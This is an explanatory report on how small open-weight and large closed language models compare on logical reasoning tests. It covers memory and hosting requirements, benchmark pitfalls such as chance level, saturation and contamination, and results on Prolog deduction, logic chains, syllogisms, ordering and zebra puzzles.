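# Small Open-Weight and Large Closed Language Models on Logical Reasoning: Size, Speed and Local Hosting

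## Model size, hosting and tests of reasoning

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it computes which piece of text is most likely to come next, adds it, and repeats until the answer is complete. Most people use such models through a service such as ChatGPT or Claude, which runs on the developer's or a cloud company's computers. Many other models are free to download, and the smallest fit on a laptop or a phone. A hospital that cannot send its text to outside computers, for example, has a reason to run a downloaded model on its own machines. Whether that model reasons worse than a hosted one depends on the task. Comparisons can easily mislead because people use "small", "open" and "local" interchangeably.

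### Parameters and memory

A language model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model answers. "3B" in a model's name means it has three billion parameters. The model reads and writes text as tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one. To write a token, the model converts the text so far into numbers and passes them through a series of layers, which multiply them by the layers' parameters. The result is a probability for every token the model could write next.

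A dense model uses every parameter to process each token. A sparse model, or mixture-of-experts, divides part of each layer into many parallel blocks (the "experts"), and a small router selects a few of them for each token. Its active size, the number of parameters used per token, is therefore smaller than its total size. MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, from the Chinese laboratory OpenBMB, has 15 billion parameters and activates 2.77 billion per token, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026).

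The memory needed to store a model's parameters is the number of parameters multiplied by the size of each. A model with 3 billion parameters takes about 6 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, and 1.5 GB at 4 bits (half a byte). The table below shows the memory in GB for four model sizes, counting only the parameters.

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 3B | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
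| Dense, 8B | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B (2.77B active) | 30 | 15 | 7.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, 117B (5.1B active) | 234 | 117 | 58.5 |

The memory calculation for the two sparse models uses their total parameters, because the router may pick any expert for any token, so all the experts have to be in memory. Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, a test of what models know about English and Kiswahili for teaching children to read, at first assumed that only the active parameters had to be. On that assumption, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would have fitted on a tablet. Its published memory requirement is within 80 GB, and users who run it report about 64 GB.

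A model's speed depends on its active size. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) explains that memory traffic limits how fast a model writes more than arithmetic does, because the processor fetches the parameters it needs for each token, uses them once, and has to fetch them again for the next. A sparse model fetches only the experts the router picks, so it writes at roughly the speed of a dense model of its active size, minus some overhead for routing. A sparse design suits a machine with plenty of memory but helps much less on a phone, where memory is scarce.

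Sood and Savelka (2026), in *Punching Above Their Weight*, say a 3B model needs 6 to 7 GB of memory at 16 bits, since models sold as "3B" often have slightly more than 3 billion parameters. They list 8 GB for the iPhone 17 and for a common graphics card (the RTX 5060), 12 GB for the iPhone 17 Pro and 16 GB for a basic MacBook Air. The model barely fits in 8 GB at 16 bits, but at 4 bits it fits on a cheap phone. Lelièvre and colleagues assume the model can use half of a phone's memory and add 25% to the parameters for overhead, which limits a 4 GB Android phone to 3.2 billion parameters and a 12 GB phone or tablet to 9.6 billion. A 32 GB graphics card holds about 22 billion at 8 bits. They estimated these limits without running a model on the devices, and they assumed that the user had closed every other application.

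The table also leaves out working memory. While it writes, a model keeps intermediate results for every token so far, in what engineers call the key-value cache, so that it need not compute them again. At 16 bits the size of this cache in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × 2

where the first 2 stands for one "key" and one "value", the last for two bytes per number, and the heads are the parallel parts of a layer that look back at earlier text. For Meta's Llama 3 8B, Patel and Singh arrive at 0.5 GB for about 4,000 tokens and 17.2 GB for 128,000, which is more than the 16 GB of the parameters themselves. That is about 131 kilobytes per token, so 30,000 tokens of intermediate reasoning would take up almost 4 GB. The effect is just as plain in a smaller model at 4 bits. The University of Virginia's *Gemma 3 Memory Requirements* gives 2.8 GB for Google's Gemma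 3 4B with a context of 4,000 tokens, and 14 GB with 128,000. A model that fits on a phone for short answers may not fit for long ones.

Quantization stores a model's parameters with fewer bits, which rounds them and can reduce accuracy. Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* describes one remedy, simulating the rounding during training so that the model adjusts to it. A published score may still come from a more precise version than the one a phone would run. Lelièvre and colleagues tested nearly all their models at 16 bits and expect lower accuracy on the devices themselves.

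### Small, open and local

There is no agreed line between small and large models. Shirali, Ooi and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing*, found upper limits of roughly 5 to 10 billion parameters in the literature, along with definitions that require only that a model run acceptably on consumer hardware. Sood and Savelka found one limit as high as 30 billion and set their own limit for "tiny" models at 3 billion. In this report, a small model is one that has up to about 10 billion parameters, or a sparse model that activates no more than that per token. This includes some sparse models that need a workstation or a server, such as gpt-oss-120b.

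Both open-weight and closed models can be large or small. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it, even if its developer keeps the training data secret. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service. Many open-weight models are very large. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1,000 billion parameters. Developers also sell small closed models alongside their flagship models, usually under names like "mini" or "nano".

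The third distinction is where the model runs. A local model runs on hardware that the organisation using it controls, and a remote one runs on someone else's. An open-weight model can be either. Shirali and colleagues used open-weight models, several with 8 billion parameters or fewer, to build a system that recognises household activities from sensor readings, but they sent every request to a commercial online service. They state that "small" in their paper does not mean that the models ran locally. OpenBMB releases the parameters of MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B and also serves the model from its own computers. An open licence lets an organisation that is worried about its data keep the text in-house, but only if the model is installed there.

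Comparing small local models with large closed ones covers only part of the range of language models, and the leading developers do not disclose how many parameters their closed models have. Nikolić (2026) points out in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* that if a closed model wins, outsiders cannot tell whether better methods, better data or greater size made the difference.

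Outside researchers can roughly estimate the sizes of closed models. Nikolić gave models short fragments from 37 famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, and counted how often they produced the correct next word, on the theory that a larger model memorises more. For 19 dense open-weight models of known size, every estimate was within a factor of two of the actual size. For sparse models the method gives only a minimum, which can be far too low. It estimated that a model with 1,000 billion parameters had at least 111 billion. Since nobody outside the companies knows which closed models are sparse, Nikolić reports minimums for all of them, ranging from 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 down to 12 billion for GPT-5.4 mini and 2 billion for GPT-5.4 nano.

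Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, instead estimated model size using 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. A model can store only a few bits of fact per parameter, so the number of rare facts it can produce gives some indication of its size. Li puts GPT-5.5 at about 4,700 billion parameters, with a margin of error of about threefold in either direction. Refusals can also distort the estimates. The method gives 1,300 billion for Claude Opus 4.6 but only 236 billion for the later Opus 4.8, a drop Li attributes to the newer model refusing to answer more often. For GPT-4.1, Nikolić's minimum of 111 billion is compatible with Li's range of 600 to 2,200 billion, but far below it. It is safe to infer that the closed flagships are large, but the cheaper closed models may well not be.

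### Logical reasoning and what resembles it

Logical reasoning, in the narrow sense, means drawing conclusions that follow from given premises. For example, if every blick is a dorf, no dorf is green, and Tam is a blick, then Tam is not green. The invented words don't matter because the premises contain all the information needed, and knowing more about the world would not help.

Other tests that developers list under "reasoning" ask for something else in addition:

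- Competition mathematics: how many pairs of positive whole numbers *a* and *b* satisfy 1/*a* + 1/*b* = 1/6, if order counts? The answer, 9, also follows strictly from what is given, but the solver has to think of rewriting the equation as (*a* − 6)(*b* − 6) = 36. Practice with similar problems helps a great deal.
- Coding: write a function that returns the second-largest number in a list. A program can check the result by running it on test lists, including awkward ones with repeated numbers.
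- Factual recall: in what year did Hackergame, a hacking contest at a Chinese university, begin? Li uses this example because no amount of thought will produce the answer (2014) for someone who has not seen it.

A test's label does not reliably show whether it measures reasoning. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, quote a question from the "Logical Fallacies" part of the MMLU test. It asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof, which is "appeal to ignorance". Someone who has never met the term cannot deduce it, so the question tests vocabulary. Many tests require both knowledge and reasoning. A science question, for example, may require a fact and then an inference. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, therefore place tests along a continuum from retrieval to reasoning and classify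 each by what most of its questions require.

A test full of obscure facts will make a small model look like a worse reasoner than it is, because recall depends more tightly on size than reasoning scores do. Li compared open-weight models released between 2023 and 2026 and found that newer models recall no more rare facts than older ones of the same size. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scores at a given size rose by about two percentage points a month. That figure is based on developer-reported scores for 30 models, and training aimed at the test could account for part of the rise.

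### Reading a score

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of computing steps for each token, but a hard problem may need many more steps than an easy one. Nwadike and colleagues explain that a model can continue for as long as the problem requires by writing down partial results and reading them back. Traces also let a small model make up for some of its disadvantage in computation. A 3B model that writes 10,000 tokens does roughly as much arithmetic as a dense 300B model that writes 100. Computation used for longer traces or repeated attempts is called test-time computation.

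Repeated attempts need their own notation, since a model usually picks its tokens partly at random and may get a question right once and wrong the next time. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct, and pass@k the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is. If each attempt at a question succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

and a model that succeeds one time in five will have at least one success in ten attempts 89% of the time. The two measures can tell quite different stories. Suppose two models both have a pass@1 of 50%, the first because it always solves the same half of the questions and the second because it solves every question half the time. With ten attempts the first still stands at 50% and the second is above 99%. In practice the second model's advantage is worth something only if somebody, or some program, can pick out the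 correct attempt.

A score also has to be compared with the chance level, the score expected from guessing, which is 25% with four options and 50% with two. Sood and Savelka tested Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible of four endings to a short scene. When the model had to answer with a letter, it scored 25.6%, about the chance level. When they counted the ending to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer, it scored 36.3%, and after training on the task with a purpose-built scoring method it reached 81%. A small model's score near chance can mean that it cannot do the task or that it is bad at the answer format.

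The opposite problem is saturation, where all the models being compared score so high that the test no longer separates them. Lelièvre and colleagues tried 377 draft questions on English with ten models of widely varying strength and dropped the 217 that all ten answered correctly. Similar scores on a saturated test don't show that a small model is as capable as a large one.

Contamination, in which test questions or close copies appear in a model's training data, is harder to detect. A correct answer may then come from memory. Nwadike and colleagues describe a milder form, in which the training data contains thousands of questions of the same type but not the test questions themselves, so the model can complete a familiar pattern with little reasoning. One defence is to generate new variants of old questions, as researchers have done with GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems.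 Another is to keep questions private, as Lelièvre and colleagues did when they published 20 questions per language and withheld the rest.

### Stages of training

Training starts with pretraining, which adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to improve its predictions of the next token across a vast amount of text. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on examples of questions with good answers. If a stronger model wrote those answers, this is a form of distillation, a common way to teach a small model to write reasoning traces. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as a number or code that must pass tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The check usually covers only the final result,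 so a faulty argument that reaches the right number earns the same reward as a sound one. OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5 1B*, the download page for a model with 1.08 billion parameters, offers three versions: one after pretraining alone, one after supervised fine-tuning, and a final one after reinforcement learning and distillation. Anyone with a laptop can run the same test on all three to see how much the later stages added.

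## Deduction tests: a 4-billion-parameter model against GPT-5.5 and Claude

A program can generate new tests of pure deduction with meaningless names and compute the answers. Such tests largely remove both contamination and large models' advantage in factual recall, so a small model should do comparatively well on them.

Three studies from 2026 found that models fail at very different points. In one, most models are close to guessing when a proof is more than ten steps deep. In another, models with 8 billion parameters or fewer follow chains of 128 steps without a mistake. In the third, when some sentences are restated with "behind" instead of "in front of", models get many questions wrong that they had answered correctly.

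### Proofs up to 22 steps deep

Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, built a test named PROLONG out of programs in Prolog, a programming language for logic. A Prolog program consists of facts and if-then rules, and a query asks whether some statement follows from them. One of their illustrations, put into English, has four rules:

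1. An employee may access a system if the employee has approval for it and has completed security training.
2. An employee has approval for a system if the system is on the authorised list and the employee has passed verification.
3. An employee has passed verification if the employee has passed a background check.
4. An employee has passed a background check if the employee has confirmed their identity.

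The facts are that the HR portal is on the authorised list and that Alice has completed the training and confirmed her identity. The query is whether she may access the portal.

Backward chaining starts from the query and works towards the facts. By rule 1, Alice needs approval and training, and the training is a fact. By rule 2, approval requires an authorised system, also a fact, and verification. By rule 3, verification requires a background check, and by rule 4, the background check requires a confirmed identity, which is the remaining fact. Every branch ends in a fact, so the query is provable. The longest branch uses four rules, so the depth is 4. To make an unprovable query, Al-Negheimish and colleagues changed one name in one of the facts. If the fact about confirmed identity named Bob instead of Alice, the proof would fail only at the last step.

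The test itself uses letters instead of words, and a rule may swap the order of its arguments, as in "p(X,Y) if q(Y,X) and s(X)". There are 100 programs for every even depth from 0 to 22, each with one provable and one unprovable query, which makes 2,400 questions with a chance level of 50%. Only one rule leads to any given statement, so a solver never has to try alternatives, but it must keep track of branches because many rules have two or more conditions. At depth 10, the median program has 95 rules, and a proof has to settle about 228 separate statements. At depth 22, there are about 2,400 rules and 5,600 statements, and the input has grown from 133 tokens to 62,000. A Prolog interpreter, an exact solver, solves even these programs in less than half a second.

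The eight models came out between February and April 2026. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Opus 4.7 are closed. The other five are open-weight: DeepSeek-V4-Pro (1,600 billion parameters), Kimi K2.6 (1,000 billion), and Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-4B from Alibaba's Qwen team. All eight wrote reasoning traces.

Every model scores near 100% at the shallowest depths, so all of them can read Prolog. GPT-5.5 keeps a high score up to depth 16 and falls to 67% at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 scores about as well through depth 12, drops sharply between 14 and 16, and is close to chance at depth 22. The other six, including GPT-5.4 mini, decline more steeply, and most are near chance beyond depth 10. An earlier version of the study, *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction* by Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim, reported that all eight models fell to chance, a stronger claim than the later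 paper makes.

At a low depth of 4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the three Qwen models averaged 97.8%, so Qwen3.5-4B was right at least 91% of the time, even if it made all of the four models' mistakes. Across all depths, Al-Negheimish and colleagues used a regression to estimate how the four models compare at equal depth and length. The odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 2.2 times as high for Qwen3.5-27B as for Qwen3.5-4B. On programs that the 27B model gets right 80% of the time, the 4B model would get about 64%. Above 27 billion parameters, size made much less difference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is about sixty times as large as Qwen3.5-27B, but its odds of a correct answer were only 1.2 times as high.

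### "Unprovable", or no answer at all

When the large models make mistakes, they mostly answer "unprovable". Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 do so more and more often beyond depth 10, and by depths 16 to 18 they rarely answer anything else. GPT-5.5 has a milder form of the same bias. Since half the queries are unprovable, a model that always gives this answer scores 50%.

The structure of the task may explain the direction of the error. A model has to settle every statement in the proof to answer "provable", but overlooking a single fact can lead it to answer "unprovable". Suppose a model settles each statement correctly 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. Even though its error rate per statement is small and constant, the share of proofs it completes would seem to collapse suddenly, from 80% at depth 10 (0.999^228) to 0.4% at depth 22 (0.999^5,604).

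The traces are consistent with this. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 97 of the 100 provable queries, citing a lack of support that was actually in the program. It correctly rejected 91 of the unprovable ones, but identified the missing fact in only 11% of those traces. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84, and identified the missing fact in 34 cases, judging by its reasoning summaries (OpenAI does not release the full traces). So even GPT-5.5's scores at this depth overstate how often it carried out the deduction.

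Both Qwen3.5 models also fail by reaching the output limit before they answer. This happens as early as depth 10, where the program is about 2,500 tokens long and the limit is about 82,000. Their traces keep getting longer with depth, while those of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 mini average under 20,000 tokens at every depth. Al-Negheimish and colleagues print one complete trace, from an older Qwen model with 30 billion parameters working on an eight-line program of depth 4. The model finds the proof in one pass, then goes through it at least three more times before answering.

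On a local machine that generates 50 tokens a second, a wrong answer that uses 82,000 tokens takes 27 minutes. According to Qwen, only 8 of the 32 layers in Qwen3.5-4B use attention that needs a growing key-value cache. Even so, the cache would reach 2.7 GB by the end of such a trace, more than the 2 GB that the parameters take up at 4 bits.

### Size, model family or output limit

Qwen3.5-27B also runs out of tokens, so small size cannot be the whole cause. The Qwen3.5 and 3.6 models had the largest token allowance in the study, against 64,000 for the others, so an unusually tight limit is not the cause either. Qwen3.6-27B, released two months later, produces traces that are longest around depths 8 to 10 and then settle at about 40,000 tokens. Since the two models are the same size, some other change between versions, most likely in training, made the difference.

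Size does matter within one generation of models. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, gave seven open-weight models programming problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens. On every set of problems, the share of attempts that ended without an answer fell sharply from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-14B and again to Qwen3-32B. Model families also differed at similar sizes. Nvidia's OpenReason-7B ran out of tokens on 27.7% of the tasks in a set of short, simple functions, where most models rarely ran out.

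The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), from the developers of another model, describes the same problem with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B. Both models never ended their traces on a noticeable share of prompts, while the larger models in both families stopped much more reliably. The developers had no firm explanation, but they suspected that the smallest models had received too little reinforcement learning on their own outputs. If so, the problem comes from how companies train small models rather than from a limit on what those models can do.

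A higher limit does not help a model that is stuck in a loop. Twist and colleagues found loops in 94% of the traces that reached the limit, counting as a loop any passage repeated at least three times over 2,000 characters or more. Their setup may have encouraged loops, since the models always picked the most probable next token. For Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen recommends some randomness and, for most uses, a penalty on repetition.

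In other cases, the token limit does lower scores. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026), a limit of 4,096 tokens cut off Qwen3-32B on 59.7% of GPQA science questions and Llama 3.3 70B on 0.5%, so a ranking at that limit partly reflects how short each model's answers are. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on simple ordering problems with a limit of 24,000 tokens. Every answer the model finished was correct, but its score was 87.0% with unfinished answers counted as wrong.

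A practical remedy is to cut the trace short and make the model answer. The Mellum2 developers did this after 32,000 tokens, because without a cap the small Qwen models scored close to zero. Twist and colleagues found that forcing an answer can raise the scores of models that tend to run out of tokens. For such models, even switching the trace off can be competitive, simply because the model then produces an answer.

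### Separating depth from length

In PROLONG, deeper proofs come with longer programs (the correlation is 0.97), so the main results cannot show which of the two lowers accuracy. Al-Negheimish and colleagues therefore generated 50 programs of depth 10 and asked about statements at several depths within each. In the Alice example, this would mean keeping all four rules but asking only whether she has passed verification, which takes two of them. The table gives the average accuracy of the four models they tested this way: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the two 27B Qwen models and Qwen3.5-4B.

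| Depth | Original: median tokens | Original: accuracy | Shared program (2,604 tokens): accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 | 99.1% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 197 | 99.1% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 351 | 97.8% | 77.3% |
| 6 | 690 | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 8 | 1,329 | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 2,543 | 69.8% | 68.3% |

At depth 0, the model only has to check whether a fact is in the program, without applying any rules. Lengthening the program lowers accuracy on this task from 99.1% to 85.5%. With the length held fixed, going from depth 0 to depth 10 lowers accuracy by another 17 points. Program length and depth also have effects of similar size in the regression. The two columns nearly agree in the last row, as they should, because both describe the same kind of problem there.

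Here, the 27B version of Qwen3.5 had five times the 4B version's odds of answering correctly, up from 2.2 times in the original test. For someone running a small model on a long rulebook, picking out the relevant rules beforehand may help about as much as shortening the proofs. The experiment included no closed model, so it does not show whether length alone hurts GPT-5.5's performance as much.

### Chains of 128 steps

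Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) got a much more favourable result for small models in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*. They ran sixteen open-weight models on two consumer graphics cards. Nine were reasoning models, which write a reasoning trace. The other seven were instruction-tuned and answered within 128 tokens, which left little room for written reasoning.

The simplest problems are chains of up to 128 steps of the form "if X0 then X1; if X1 then X2", with random strings as names. The model is told that X0 holds and has to decide whether the last item is True, False or Indeterminate. A second set hides a four-step chain among up to 128 irrelevant rules. In a third set, one premise contradicts the middle of a five-step chain (the rules imply X2, but another line states that X2 is false), and Islam and colleagues count Indeterminate as correct. The table compares six of the models with a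 baseline that always answers True.

| Model | 128-step chain | 128 irrelevant rules | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "True" | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B (instruction-tuned) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B (instruction-tuned) | 100% | 100% | 0.3% |
| Phi-4-mini (instruction-tuned) | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 42.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 70% | 80% | 72.5% |
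| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 72.5% |

The right answer to every problem in the first two sets is True, so a model could get full marks without following any of the steps. Islam and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations that the differences between the sets may reflect a preference for certain answers, and that a better test would balance the labels. They still conclude that the length of a chain is not the main obstacle, but their data cannot support that for the instruction-tuned models. Deleting one rule from the middle of half the chains would have shown whether the models were following the steps.

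Jiang and Zhai ran something close to this missing control. They generated sets of if-then rules in which half of the goals follow and the other half fail because of one break in the derivation. Eight models, including GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B, answered without writing out their reasoning. With 32 rules, all eight scored within four percentage points of chance. These problems are harder than a plain chain because they also contain irrelevant rules and rules with several conditions, but the results still make it doubtful that a 7B model follows 128 steps when it gives a one-word answer.

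The evidence is better for the reasoning models. To reach this stage, they had to answer True at least 95% of the time on a four-step chain with one irrelevant rule. When Islam and colleagues added a contradiction to an almost identical prompt, several of these models switched to Indeterminate in more than half of the trials, which a model that always gave the same answer could not do. Size was a poor predictor of which models detected the contradiction. An 8B model tied with gpt-oss-20b at 72.5%, while the 14B version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 52.5%. With 40 trials each, these differences are uncertain by about 15 points in either direction.

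Islam and colleagues also excluded any trial in which a model ran out of tokens. This makes sense for measuring logic alone, but it hides the kind of failure that hurt the Qwen3.5 models' results in PROLONG. Phi-4-reasoning-plus got a perfect score on 128-step chains on the smaller card, but that score is based on the three answers it finished out of twenty.

It is debatable whether Indeterminate is the right answer when premises contradict each other. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every statement, including the one in the question, and the prompt included no instructions for handling contradictions.

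### Syllogisms under two logics

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two statements such as "all S are P" or "some S are not P", and its validity can depend on which logic the reader assumes. In traditional logic, "all unicorns are mammals" implies that some unicorns are mammals, because "all" presupposes that unicorns exist. Modern logic has no such presupposition, so only 15 of the 24 traditionally valid forms of syllogism are valid in it. The other nine need an extra premise that the things in question exist.

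In *A Syllogistic Probe*, Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested models on 9,600 syllogisms in these 24 forms, in English and Chinese. GPT-5 always followed modern logic. On the English items about things that exist, Qwen3-8B matched modern logic 69.6% of the time when it answered directly and 97.7% when it wrote a trace first. Scores with a trace did not rise steadily with size. The 14B version scored 87.5%, the 32B version 84.5% and the sparse 235B version 97.8%. Zang and colleagues attribute the improvement with traces to the reinforcement learning behind them, because prompting a model to think step by step and distillation from DeepSeek-R1 both had weaker effects.

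They also conclude that small models reason by traditional logic, but that is hard to tell from their data, for the same reason as with the 128-step chains. All 24 forms are valid in traditional logic and only 15 are valid in modern logic, so a model that accepts every form scores 100% by the traditional standard and 62.5% by the modern one. Qwen3-0.6B gets exactly these scores in English, so it may simply be accepting every form.

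### The same order in different words

Each problem in Jiang and Zhai's main test describes a line of 4 to 1,024 people through shuffled comparisons of neighbours, such as "Amy is in front of Bob". The question is whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. Yes and no are equally common answers, so a model can't score well by always giving the same one. Each problem also has a twin, with some sentences reworded ("Bob is behind Amy") and the order shuffled again, to test whether a model that got the original right still answers correctly.

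For each pair of problems the model gets both right, both wrong or only one right. If R, D and U are the shares of these outcomes, then

R + D + U = 1, and average accuracy = R + U/2.

Models with the same accuracy can therefore differ in how often they solve both versions of a problem. A model that scores 70% on each wording may get both right in anywhere from 40% to 70% of pairs. On problems with 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 averaged 73.1% accuracy but solved both versions in only 56.8% of pairs. The next table gives results across all lengths. Its last column is for the same problems with "left of" and "right of" in place of "in front of" and "behind".

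| Model | Original wording | Reworded | Both right | Original, left/right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.1% | 87.1% | 83.6% | 80.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1% | 89.8% | 85.4% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 70.0% | 72.0% | 54.6% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.4% | 72.9% | 63.2% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.6% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 64.2% |

Qwen3.5-9B is barely above chance on questions that use "front" and "behind", and GPT-5 is far ahead of it. But the closed models' lead over Qwen3.5-27B reverses when the words change to "left" and "right", partly because GPT-4.1 then answers yes to 78% of the questions in their original wording. The gap is therefore weak evidence about the ability to put things in order.

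None of these models wrote a reasoning trace, because Jiang and Zhai switched thinking off in the Qwen models and set GPT-5 to minimal effort. People would normally allow more reasoning on a logic problem, and this makes a large difference to accuracy. GPT-5.4 scored 77.1% on the original wording with no reasoning, 97.7% with low effort and 99.9% with high effort, where its traces averaged about 2,000 tokens. It reached 99.4% on the reworded problems.

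A sample problem in the paper suggests that the rewording may introduce errors. It contains the sentence "Mark is behind Donna" where the line of people requires the reverse, so the question has no definite answer. If the generator made this mistake often, it would explain part of the drop on reworded problems. GPT-5.4's near-perfect score is evidence that the mistake was not frequent, although its prompts came from a different version of the generator.

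Jiang and Zhai also tried to improve the 9B model through training. Supervised fine-tuning on other relations, such as seniority and arrival order, left its score on front and behind at about 55%. Reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers and a bonus for agreement between wordings, raised it to 81.2%, level with the untrained 27B model, without a longer trace. The training problems contained no words for positions in a line. The two methods used different data, and the reinforcement learning result is the better of two runs. On lines of 256 people or more, the trained model's answers to the two wordings still agreed no more often than a biased guesser's would.

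### Why the breaking points differ

The tests measure problem size in units that are hard to compare. A 128-step chain has 128 rules and a single path to follow, while a PROLONG proof of depth 10 branches and has about 228 statements to settle. A line of 1,024 people has the largest count, but Jiang and Zhai point out that it has a shortcut. The person at the front appears in only one comparison, as the one in front, so that sentence alone gives away the answer.

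They also differ in what they let a model get away with:

| | PROLONG | Logic Chain | Ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | half provable, half not | always True, or always Indeterminate | half yes, half no |
| Written trace | yes | only the reasoning models | no, in the main comparison |
| Unfinished answers | count as wrong | left out | count as wrong in accuracy, left out of pairs |

PROLONG is the strictest of the three tests and the only one that compares small open-weight models with closed flagships when both write traces. GPT-5.5 stays accurate up to depth 16, while most of the other models are near chance beyond depth 10. This gap is wide when measured in statements, because a proof at depth 16 has about 1,560 of them, roughly seven times as many as at depth 10.

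How often that matters depends on the size of the proofs people need. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, 2025) compared the complexity that reasoning models can handle with that of large real-world knowledge graphs, interaction graphs and collections of proofs. The models could handle most of the real examples, but a long tail was too complex for them. A 4B model can easily handle a four-rule policy check like Alice's, provided it stops reasoning in time to answer.

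## Logic-grid puzzles and the use of an exact solver

A solver working on a logic-grid puzzle may have to try a placement, run into a contradiction and go back, which is never necessary in PROLONG, the deduction test by Al-Negheimish and colleagues. Logic-grid puzzles are also called zebra puzzles because solvers of the first one, which appeared in 1962, had to work out who owns the zebra (*MultiZebraLogic*, Bruun and Smart, 2025).

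Small models are bad at this search, but many can translate the clues into a form an ordinary program can work with. When a program does the search, a 4B model's score on the standard set of these puzzles rises from 53% to 85%. Part of that rise is because a tight limit on how much the model could write held down its score when it worked alone.

### A puzzle with three houses

Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) give the following example in *ZebraLogic*, a test made of 1,000 such puzzles. Three houses stand in a row, numbered from left to right. Each has one resident (Arnold, Eric or Peter), one drink (milk, tea or water) and one hobby (cooking, gardening or photography), and nothing occurs twice. There are six clues:

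1. Arnold is not in the first house.
2. Eric drinks milk.
3. The photographer is not in the first house.
4. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
5. Arnold drinks water.
6. The milk drinker is not in the second house.

The milk drinker has a neighbour on the left (clue 4), so can't live in house 1. Clue 6 rules out house 2, which puts the milk drinker in house 3 and the cook in house 2. Eric drinks milk (clue 2). Arnold is not in house 1 (clue 1) and house 3 is taken, so Arnold lives in house 2 and Peter in house 1. Arnold drinks water (clue 5), so Peter drinks tea. The photographer is not in house 1 (clue 3) and the cook is in house 2, so Eric is the photographer and Peter the gardener.

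The three names can be arranged in 3! = 6 ways, and so can the drinks and the hobbies, which makes 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible assignments. With *N* houses and *M* attributes the number is

(*N*!)^*M*

and for six houses with six attributes it is 720^6, or about 1.4 × 10^17. A computer that checked a billion assignments a second would need more than four years to go through them all. Solvers avoid this because each clue rules out many assignments at once, but the problem is NP-complete: a proposed solution is easy to check, while no known method finds one quickly for every large puzzle.

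### ZebraLogic scores in 2025 and since

ZebraLogic has 40 puzzles for each of 25 sizes, from two houses with two attributes to six houses with six attributes. Lin and colleagues group the puzzles by the number of possible assignments: small (under a thousand), medium (up to a million), large (up to 10 billion) and extra-large. A puzzle counts as solved only if the whole grid is right. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved by some of the models available at the time.

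| Model | All | Small | Medium | Large | Extra-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.8 | 39.4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.9 | 67.8 | 10.4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32.6 | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.7 | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2 | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| o1 | 81.0 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |

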